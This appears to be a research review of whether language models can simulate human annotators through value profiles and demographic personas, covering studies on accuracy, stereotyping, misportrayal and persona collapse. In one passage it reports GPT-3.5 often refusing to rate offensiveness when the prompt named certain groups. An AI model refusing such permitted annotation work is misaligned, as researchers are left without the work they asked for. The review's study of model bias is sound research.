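The profiles in Dynamic Moral Profiling don't describe individual people, so they can't predict what a particular rater would say. Sorensen and colleagues instead have one model write a profile from each rater's past answers and a second model use that profile to predict the rater's new answers. The first model is prompted to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that might explain the past answers. It may speculate, but the beliefs should be general enough to apply to other situations. If a rater found it acceptable both to skip a cousin's wedding and to refuse to host a parent, the profile might say that the rater puts personal boundaries before family duty.

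The first model infers a rater's values from only a few answers, and it may infer the wrong ones because many different values could explain the same answers. However, the profile is ordinary text, so the rater could read and correct it.

The profiles change the predictions in sensible ways. For "choosing not to get a vaccine", a profile that stressed individual liberty led to a 92% probability of "moral", and one that put the collective good first led to a 94% probability of "immoral". Sorensen and colleagues gave pairs of profiles and pairs of predictions to another model and asked it to match each profile with its prediction. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

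### Measuring the information in a profile

To measure how much a profile reveals about a rater, Sorensen and colleagues compare the second model's predictions with and without the profile. For each prediction, they calculate the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. The information in a profile is the average loss without it minus the average loss with it.

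They do the same with the rater's past answers pasted directly into the prompt. Dividing the first result by the second gives the share of useful information that the profile keeps. In DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, the average loss was 0.668 with no information about the rater, 0.594 with a profile and 0.563 with up to 16 past answers. The profile lowered the loss by 0.074 and the past answers lowered it by 0.105, so the profile kept about 70% of the useful information.

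Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the second model to use each type of information, training it on half of the raters and testing it on the other half. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly in the four large datasets. The last column shows the share of information that the profile kept.

| Dataset | No rater information | All demographics | Profile | Past answers | Information kept |
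|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76% |
| DICES | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71% |
| Moral judgements (ValuePrism) | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94% |

Profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in all four datasets, but DICES had little to begin with. Past answers raised accuracy there by about five percentage points, and profiles by four. Even the best information left much of the variation between raters unexplained.

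The most impressive figure, 94%, is the least relevant to replacing human annotators, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate "rater" instead of using people. A profile only had to recover something like "honesty" from a set of judgements about honesty, whereas real people hold many values at once and apply them inconsistently.

The 70% figure also depends on the model that wrote the profiles, which was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Profiles written by a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, kept 33% of the information for hate speech, and for DICES they made predictions worse than they were with no profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so current ones may write better profiles.

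Up to eight raw past answers, pasted into the prompt, contained as much information as a Gemini profile in the opinion survey, and more in the hate speech data and DICES, even though the profile drew on every available answer. A researcher who only wants accurate predictions could skip the profile, but people can read and edit a profile and use it to see why raters disagree.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that the second model predicted less accurately and gave worse estimates of its own uncertainty when they prompted it without training it on the dataset. Their main results therefore overstate what prompting alone would achieve.

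### Profiles compared with demographics

In the hate speech data and DICES, knowing all of a rater's demographic attributes made almost no difference, while profiles contained far more information. In the opinion survey, however, demographics did slightly better than profiles. Nearly all of that advantage came from politics and religion, which are close to being values themselves. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 units of information, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. Combining profiles with demographics worked better than using either alone, and matched the accuracy of using up to 32 past answers.

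A handful of profiles can stand in for many raters. Sorensen and colleagues chose a few profiles from a pool of 100 and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted their past answers. In the DICES dataset, two profiles kept 60% of the useful information and eight kept 93%. The two-profile version mainly separated raters who tolerated offensive language from those who reacted strongly to it, and both groups included raters of different ages, genders and races. A panel balanced on those attributes could therefore still have too many tolerant raters.

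Sorensen and colleagues also simulated a whole panel, which is closer to what a researcher replacing annotators needs. For each item, they took 100 rater profiles and estimated the probability that any two would agree. These estimates correlated positively with real agreement in three datasets, and the correlation was statistically significant in two, but they explained less than 20% of the variation between items. Some of the shortfall is noise, because each item had only about five human ratings. Still, the method predicted individuals well without reliably estimating which items divide people.

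Other evidence also suggests that demographics add little once a prompt describes a person's values. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), simulated people from 12 countries retook a large values survey using written accounts of their values. Removing their demographic details lowered average accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. This was an easy test because the accounts gave the models direct evidence about the values in the survey. Demographics might still help predict judgements on unrelated questions.

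### Individual verdicts on Reddit, and profiles from a questionnaire

Values played a much smaller role in a test with real people's moral verdicts. In *SOLAR*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) tried to predict how eight commenters on r/AmITheAsshole, each with at least 1,782 verdicts, would judge new stories. For each story, they gave GPT-4o five items from the commenter's history, chosen either because the old and new stories were similar or because they involved similar conflicts between values. For the brother's loan, the second method might find a comment in which the person had weighed family support against financial independence.

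| Information given to GPT-4o | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Comments by random people | 72.2 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 |
| The person's comments on similar stories | 76.8 |
| The same, including some with a different verdict | 77.4 |
| The person's trade-offs between values | 78.1 |

The full value-based method scored about six points higher than using a stranger's comments, but less than one point higher than using the best selection of raw comments. The raw comments worked slightly better for two commenters who almost always answered "acceptable". Lee and Goldwasser had far more history for these people than a typical study would have for its annotators, so the small gain from knowing the person is discouraging.

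All these methods need past judgements from each rater, but a questionnaire can measure values without them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses profiles from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample. Each participant read 57 short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each described person was to them. Averaging related items gives scores for 19 values, which are adjusted for how high the participant's ratings were overall.

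A researcher could reuse such a collection for many sets of items without recruiting anyone new, though the model would still have to predict how someone with those values would judge each item. The 2026 paper selects 152 profiles that differ from one another as much as possible, which should help a model cover a wide range of views. But that panel would overrepresent people with unusual values, so a researcher who wants realistic proportions of each view would do better to sample at random from all 959 profiles.

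## Demographic personas tested against the groups they name

Unlike a value profile, a demographic persona such as "You are a 62-year-old woman" requires no past answers or questionnaire from a real person. Researchers test a persona by collecting ratings from real members of the group and checking whether the model's answers move closer to those ratings when the prompt names the group. In the most detailed test of this kind, Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas slightly improved most base models. Personas made almost no difference on average to instruction-tuned models, and they moved those models' answers further from the ratings of Black annotators.

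### Early tests and the effect of wording

Beck and colleagues gave 17 instruction-tuned models profiles listing gender, race, age, education and politics, and tested them on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance. For each text, they compared the model's majority answer across five profiles with its answer without a profile. Dolly-V2, a small model, changed the most, with different answers for more than 80% of texts. Which answers changed depended heavily on the model, and no text's answer changed in all 17 models.

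The changes brought little improvement. Only two of the datasets recorded who the raters were. On those, InstructGPT predicted individual raters' toxicity labels correctly 43% of the time without a profile and 44% with one. For sentiment, the figures were 34% and 37%.

For the other five datasets, Beck and colleagues used the profiles of the toxicity raters. Accuracy still rose on some of these datasets, for example from 58% to 64% for the model OPT-IML on comments from news sites. The people profiled hadn't rated those comments, so a match with the actual raters can't explain the gain. Taking the majority of five answers may have helped by itself.

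When Beck and colleagues paraphrased the instruction but kept the profile, InstructGPT changed 2% to 14% of its answers, depending on the dataset, and OPT-IML changed up to 35%. An effect measured with only one wording may therefore come from that wording rather than from the profile.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023; final version 2025), Sun, Pei and colleagues tested nine models on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. When the prompt mentioned no identity, all nine models came closer to the average ratings of White people than to those of Black or Asian people. Seven were also closer to women's politeness ratings than to men's.

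Naming a group had inconsistent effects. The prompts asked for a group's perspective rather than assigning a persona, for example by asking how offensive a White person would find the text. Naming race brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to those of Black raters but made no difference for GPT-4. On politeness, it moved both models' ratings further from those of Black raters. GPT-3.5 also refused fairly often to rate offensiveness when the prompt named certain groups, such as Black people.

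Some of the predictions' apparent closeness to White raters is probably due to noise. Each comment has about nine offensiveness ratings, mostly from White people, so the Black or Asian average often depends on one or two raters. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and any prediction will tend to look further from them.

### Zodiac signs and house numbers as placebos

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual POPQUORN ratings instead of group averages. Even so, the models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by about 0.2 points on the five-point offensiveness scale and 0.15 on the politeness scale. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, so a 40-year age difference would matter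 at least as much as race. Together, the demographic attributes explained little of the distance between models and raters.

Schäfer and colleagues also tested whether demographic details change a model's answers more than irrelevant ones do. Their placebo prompts described a person by height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoyed. Demographic profiles changed the ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points, and some placebo changes were larger.

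Only the changes from demographic personas followed a pattern. Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points for personas aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, whereas no zodiac sign or house number stood out. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting has a systematic effect, in contrast to earlier studies such as Beck and colleagues'.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Each pattern appeared in only one of the two models, and the researchers ran each prompt once at default settings, so some of the changes may be random. They also measured how much a persona changed the answers compared with a generic prompt, but didn't check whether the new answers were closer to the group's own. A model that applied a stereotype about older people would also produce a systematic effect.

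### Scoring a model with and without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues tested the direction of the change. Their data contain 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts. People rated on a five-point scale how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, or how polite a workplace email was.

The 23 models come from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. All have downloadable weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, 11 are the instruction-tuned versions of those models, and one is an additional instruction-tuned model. The test has four steps.

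1. Ask the model to rate a text without a profile, and read the probability of each of the five answers.
2. Ask again with a profile that gives one or two attributes, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White."
3. Compare both predictions with the ratings that people in the named group gave the text. The similarity score is based on Earth Mover's Distance, and 1 is a perfect match.
4. Subtract the score without the profile from the score with it. A positive result means that the profile brought the model closer to the group.

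The Reddit comment from the earlier Earth Mover's Distance example shows how this works. The comment was about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The columns run from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

| Share of ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
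| Llama 70B, "man" | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B, "woman" | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The "man" profile raised the similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91, while the "woman" profile raised the similarity to the women's only from 0.64 to 0.67. With the "woman" profile, the model almost ruled out the top three ratings, although two of the four women had chosen one of them. The similarity still rose because the model's rating without a profile had been too high for both groups.

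### Whose ratings the models match by default

Without a profile, all the base models and either most or all of the instruction-tuned ones (the paper reports both) were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. With the three tasks pooled, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The gap between men and women was under 0.01. Most base models were closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

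The pattern is less uniform within each task. On offensiveness, only 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black raters, and the average difference across all 12 was 0.023. Nine of the 12 were closest to raters with a high school education or less. On politeness, Asian raters were the closest racial group for half of the instruction-tuned models. The models' closeness to White and college-educated raters is an average over three tasks, so it may not hold for a new one.

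The default also depends on which raters are available for comparison. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats a model as one more annotator, summarises its answers, and looks for the most similar humans in a dataset whose raters come from several world regions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model was closest to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures. When the summaries came from three other datasets, the closest raters were consistently women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and the furthest were young men from sub-Saharan Africa.

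### Which models and groups a profile helps

In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, profiles raised the average score of 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they raised the average score of five, lowered it for five and left it unchanged for two.

Adding a profile raised base models' scores by an average of 0.014, but this isn't a reason to prefer them, because instruction-tuned models were already 0.077 ahead without one. Larger models matched people better overall, and among instruction-tuned models the correlation between the logarithm of size and the score was 0.85. But size was almost unrelated to the benefit from a profile, with a correlation of 0.016 across all 23 models.

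The near-zero average for instruction-tuned models combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought these models slightly closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education. They moved the models further from Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees, and Black raters, with the largest shift, 0.033, for Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues say this helps majority groups and harms minority groups. That is only roughly right, since women are half the population and people with graduate degrees aren't usually considered disadvantaged.

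Naming the group reduced similarity mainly on offensiveness, where it fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.087 for Black women, and 0.035 each for Asian raters and for women. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one point further from those of the Black raters. On politeness, no minority profile made the match worse.

On average, profiles brought the base models closer to every group. Since each pair of models shares the same initial training, Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effect in the instruction-tuned models. The comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible. The prompts also differed slightly in format, with chat for the instruction-tuned models and plain text for the base models.

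### Real differences and stereotyped ones

A model that represented a group faithfully would change its ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone else's, so Occhipinti and colleagues compared the two amounts. In the table, "real" is the group's average rating minus the average of all raters, and "shift" is how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' average rating. Both use a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

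| Group | Offensiveness, real | Offensiveness, shift | Politeness, real | Politeness, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 | +0.050 | +0.005 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.016 | −0.011 |

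Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but their profile raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype of the group instead of the group's own judgement.

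The table also contains some evidence in the models' favour. On offensiveness, the White profile lowered ratings, the Asian profile barely changed them and the Black profile raised them, which is the right order. The models seem to capture some of how these groups differ on offensiveness, but little of how they differ on politeness.

Exaggeration can't fully explain the losses either. The profile for Black men raised offensiveness ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but still made the match worse. This is probably because instruction-tuned models already rated the comments as more offensive than people did, so even a correct increase moved their ratings further from people's. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more the match worsened, with a correlation of −0.93.

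The same mechanism produced gains on politeness. Without a profile, the models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so nearly any increase was an improvement. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

A better score with a profile is weak evidence that the model represents the group, because the profile may only have offset a general error. A researcher could first correct the model's overall level using a small human sample and then test whether the profile adds anything. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't try this, and the correction might remove some of the losses for Black raters.

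### Small groups and the controls for them

The texts averaged about six ratings each, and many had only one from a Black or an Asian rater. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped non-binary and Hispanic raters because there were too few. They ran several checks on whether the small numbers could have produced their results.

The comparison was repeated 20 times with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, to make the groups comparable. The base models' closer agreement with White raters shrank substantially and sometimes reversed, so the number of raters accounted for much of it. Every instruction-tuned model still agreed more with White raters, but by a smaller margin.

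The study also measured the effect of profiles by checking whether the model's most likely answer was the group's most common one, which ignores how spread out the predictions are. On this measure, the base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, and the effect kept the same direction for 14 of 16 groups. Randomly redrawing the raters and models 2,000 times gave a 95% interval of −0.132 to −0.051 for Black women on offensiveness, so that loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

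In a second version of the prompt, the model described itself in an interview ("I am White") before rating the text. With this wording, profiles made instruction-tuned models worse on average for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. Profiles therefore made the models worse for Black raters with both wordings, but improved them for some other groups only with the first.

One rater per text cannot show the range of views within a group. When predictions are scored against single ratings, the one with the best expected score puts all its probability on the group's median answer. For Black and Asian raters, the study therefore mostly measures whether a profile brings a model closer to a typical rating, and is weaker evidence of whether the model reproduces disagreement among them. All the scores also come from answer probabilities, which can differ from what a model would write.

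### Adding more attributes

A fuller description might work better than "Black" alone, if that is too crude. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, which makes 255 combinations for toxicity alone. It used five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

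Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes and never with the full set, although a few models did best with four or five on sentiment or emotion. The gains were clearest on toxicity, where Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included the rater's LGBTQ status and politics, and Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion.

These best scores overstate how well the method works, because some of 255 prompts will do well by luck. The comparison is also unfair to the full profile, since there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attributes and only one way to include all eight. But luck would favour the sizes with the most combinations, so it doesn't explain why agreement usually peaked at three attributes or fewer.

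On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile. Adding race to the prompt lowered kappa by about 0.10 for Llama and by 0.14 for DeepSeek, which left DeepSeek at only 0.101. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped, raising Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256. This is compatible with the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black raters, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues scored all raters together, and most were White. Overall agreement could therefore rise while the match with Black raters got worse.

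The attributes that would help were also hard to predict. The researchers ranked the attributes by how strongly they predicted people's labels, and separately by how well a model did when the prompt included each one. They compared the two rankings for each combination of model and task, and none of the 25 correlations was statistically significant. A team would therefore need human labels to choose its attributes, which removes much of the saving.

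### Personas and the reasons for a label

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, asked GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B to label texts and pick out the words that justified each label. For film reviews and commonsense questions, they also had labels and justifying words from six groups of people, divided by age (younger or older) and by race or ethnicity (Black, Hispanic or White).

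Personas that matched these groups did not significantly improve either the labels or the chosen words. The 12 personas also gave nearly the same labels, with agreement between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Groups may differ little on these tasks, since most people can tell whether a film review is positive.

Hate speech is a more contested subject, but that dataset didn't record who the raters were, so Yang and colleagues could only check whether a persona brought a model closer to the majority label. Of 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral's labels and 16 made Qwen's worse. None significantly improved the choice of words.

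Mistral's best personas were an atheist, a White person and someone "not lonely", and they were among its best whether a post targeted a religion, a race or nobody. All three models tended to label harmless posts as offensive and offensive posts as hate speech, and the best personas did so less often. As in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, a persona could improve the score by reducing a general error.

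The models' written reasoning contained open stereotypes. For example, GPT-OSS judged a post joking that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. Answering as a person with no formal education, it began "I ain't never been to school much" and called the post offensive. As a person with higher education, it discussed power dynamics and called the post hate speech, and as a right-wing person it called the post normal. Politics produced the most disagreement between personas in all three models, which fits the earlier finding by Sorensen and colleagues that political views are far more informative about a rater's opinions than race or sex.

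Sarumi and colleagues wrote personas for the actual annotators of two small datasets. Six people had labelled tweets about Brexit, three of them Muslims or immigrants and three with a Western background. These annotators agreed with one another at 0.35, while Llama 2 13B's personas agreed at 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the temperature. The persona of a Muslim migrant man most closely matched two annotators with a Western background.

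In a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, seven of the eight annotators were closest to the same persona, a white British woman, and six of the eight personas were not the closest match for any annotator. This is weak evidence about current models because it comes from Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Another problem with the Brexit comparison is that the sample prompt asks whether a tweet expresses hate towards Brexit, whereas the annotators judged whether it was hate speech.

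### What a model learns from real raters

The models in these studies may lack information about how groups rate texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether training could supply it. They combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 US annotators and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label. The model received one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary annotator ID number; or the text with both the demographics and the ID.

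When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, demographic attributes improved the predictions somewhat. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID did not improve them further. An ID contains no information about a person's background, so the model must have learned each annotator's habits, such as a tendency to give low ratings.

When the test used annotators who hadn't appeared in training, neither attributes nor IDs made a noticeable difference. IDs couldn't have helped, since they are meaningless for a new person. But if the model had learned how, say, older Black women tend to rate comments, the attributes should have helped with an older Black woman who wasn't in the training data.

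A further comparison shows that demographic attributes had seemed useful because the model used rare profiles to identify individual annotators. Most of the improvement was for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else shared. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

These results don't rule out demographic differences. Four of the five datasets had only 104 to 506 annotators, so a model saw few examples of any particular combination of demographic traits. A group difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would also be hard to detect when predicting individual labels, though it could matter for the group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues mainly trained one fairly small model and left out politics and religion. They also cite an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions but annotator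 IDs didn't.

Still, the largest dataset had 1,481 annotators and gave the same result. If a model doesn't learn a usable link between demographics and ratings from thousands of labelled examples, a one-line persona is unlikely to provide one.

On texts that divided the annotators, learning individual habits through annotator IDs brought predictions closer to the real distribution of ratings than using the text alone. In four of the five tasks, predictions with IDs were almost as accurate on these texts as on texts where people mostly agreed. This method can extend an existing panel to new texts, but somebody first has to recruit the panel and collect its ratings.

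### Misportrayed and flattened groups

Ratings on a five-point scale show little about how a model portrays a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson therefore studied free-text answers to nine questions in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They tested four models from 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones.

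Wang and colleagues argue that the way developers train language models causes two problems, misportrayal and flattening. Text on the internet rarely records who wrote it, and a phrase like "a blind person" may well come from somebody else writing about blind people. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore misportray the group by reproducing what others think of it. Flattening arises because training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which favours a group's typical answer over the variety within the group, such as differences between Black and White women.

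To measure misportrayal, the researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders who imitated the group, then checked which set the model's answers resembled more. They used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per group. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

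On questions that resembled annotation, such as whether and why a message is toxic, Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal. The personas had little effect on the model's answers, and the human participants' identities had little effect on theirs. The researchers tested only gender and race on these questions, with three messages. For someone replacing annotators, misportrayal is therefore a bigger risk when the model has to give reasons or opinions than when it only picks a label.

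Two changes reduced these problems but did not remove them. Prompting with names that suggest a Black man, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black men than the label "Black man" did, perhaps because names appear beside the texts people write. A higher temperature made the answers more varied. When the aim is only to collect a wider range of responses, Wang and colleagues suggest describing people by behaviour or political orientation instead, which doesn't require treating race or gender as the cause of an opinion.

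## Controlled tests of what narrows the spread of answers

Even detailed personas can produce flattened groups. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, religion, occupation, hobbies and politics. On a personality questionnaire, most of the models' answers still clustered more than people's. They call this persona collapse, meaning that a model given many different personas returns a narrow or clustered set of answers. They also tested moral scenarios but had no human answers for comparison, so the evidence there is weaker.

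### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

The questionnaire has 44 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Xiao and colleagues treat a respondent's 44 answers as a point in space, so that respondents with similar answers lie close together. They use three measures to compare the personas' points with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

- Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each human point, just large enough to take in that person's nearest neighbours, and count the spheres that contain at least one persona.
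- Uniformity is how evenly the points spread out. The score is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
- Complexity is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ. If the answers depended only on how outgoing a persona was, the points would lie along a line and complexity would be 1.

The effective number of answers is a separate measure, equal to 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each answer. It ranges from 1, when every persona gives the same answer, to 5, when all five answers are equally common. A 60–40 split between two answers gives 1.9.

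| Model | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Effective answers, personality | Effective answers, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 2.86 |
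| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |

Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods but had half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, gave varied answers, but almost none resembled a real person's. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely raised coverage. Human coverage is 1.00 by construction, and a fresh sample of people would score somewhat lower.

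The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them. They put personas with a "high" level of a trait more than six standard deviations above those with a "low" level, while psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Some of the clustering probably comes from the personas themselves, since every trait was labelled low, neutral or high, and a model that follows such labels closely tends to produce separate groups. But Qwen3-32B also formed clusters when given the profiles of the 2,058 human participants, so the invented personas can't fully explain the clustering.

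### Moral scenarios without human answers

In each of the 131 moral scenarios, the author describes a conflict and the model rates whether the author or the other people are in the wrong. The effective number of answers ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 out of five. At 1.2, about nine in ten personas gave the same answer. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 scenarios.

Without human ratings, nobody can tell which of these figures is wrong. If nine people in ten agree about a scenario, 1.2 is about right and 4.3 is far too high. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had the widest spread on the moral scenarios, chose the middle answer 84% of the time on the personality questionnaire. Its moral answers may vary because they are partly random. Xiao and colleagues describe repeated samples only for a third task, in which the personas introduced themselves, so readers can't tell how much of the spread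 in moral answers comes from differences between personas and how much from differences between runs.

The missing comparison also limits Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning a model for role-play narrows its simulated population. The conclusion holds for personality, where the effective number of answers fell from 3.36 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.36 in CoSER-Llama-8B, which is built on it. But on the moral scenarios, the same fine-tuning raised the number from 2.99 to 4.27.

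Political ideology, which had four categories, explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings. Four arbitrary categories would explain about 0.26% of the variance among 1,144 personas by chance, so the effect is close to zero. However, the prompt told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which works against the instruction to answer from the persona's perspective. Politics may also matter little to people when they judge everyday quarrels.

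Personas can change a model's moral answers when the question is about the persona's own principles. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer 30 questions from a standard moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times over. They averaged the ten ratings for each persona to remove most of the random variation. The standard deviation between personas was then 0.66 to 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the model. This spread does not measure whether the personas' answers match those of the people they describe.

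### Whether models reproduce differences between human groups

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared language models' moral answers with people's. The human answers came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers grouped participants by up to four attributes, such as country, education, religiosity and politics, and picked pairs of groups that disagreed strongly. They then gave models the matching personas and checked whether the pairs that disagreed more among people also disagreed more in the model's answers, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

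| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.29 | −0.30 |

None of the models reproduced the pattern. Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret this as flattening, but the correlations can't establish that, because a model could keep every pair of groups far apart and still rank the pairs wrongly. The correlations are also lower because only pairs that disagreed strongly were selected. The human distances for these pairs differ less than those for randomly chosen pairs would, and some pairs probably ranked high only because small groups give noisy results. The evidence does show that the size of the gap between two simulated groups is a poor guide to the real one.

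Longer persona descriptions didn't help models match human moral judgements. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expanded ten moral personas by 1,200 to 1,500 tokens without changing their attributes. The matching score changed by at most 0.04, and personas that had matched people poorly still did.

### Preference training and the taste for typical text

Preference training is often suspected of narrowing the spread of answers. After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and train the model to produce the kind of response that raters prefer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used for this training, reports that the training often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

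The raters' taste may be part of the reason. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. No amount of extra preference data would remove this typicality bias, because more data would only give a more precise estimate of the same taste.

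A mild bias toward typical text could make a split in answers much more lopsided. The usual mathematical model of preference training multiplies an answer's original probability p by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If raters' taste for typical text adds α ln p to the reward, the new probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6 on the loan story, and only typicality affects the reward. The 60–40 split becomes 77–23 when α/β = 2 and 88–12 when α/β = 4.

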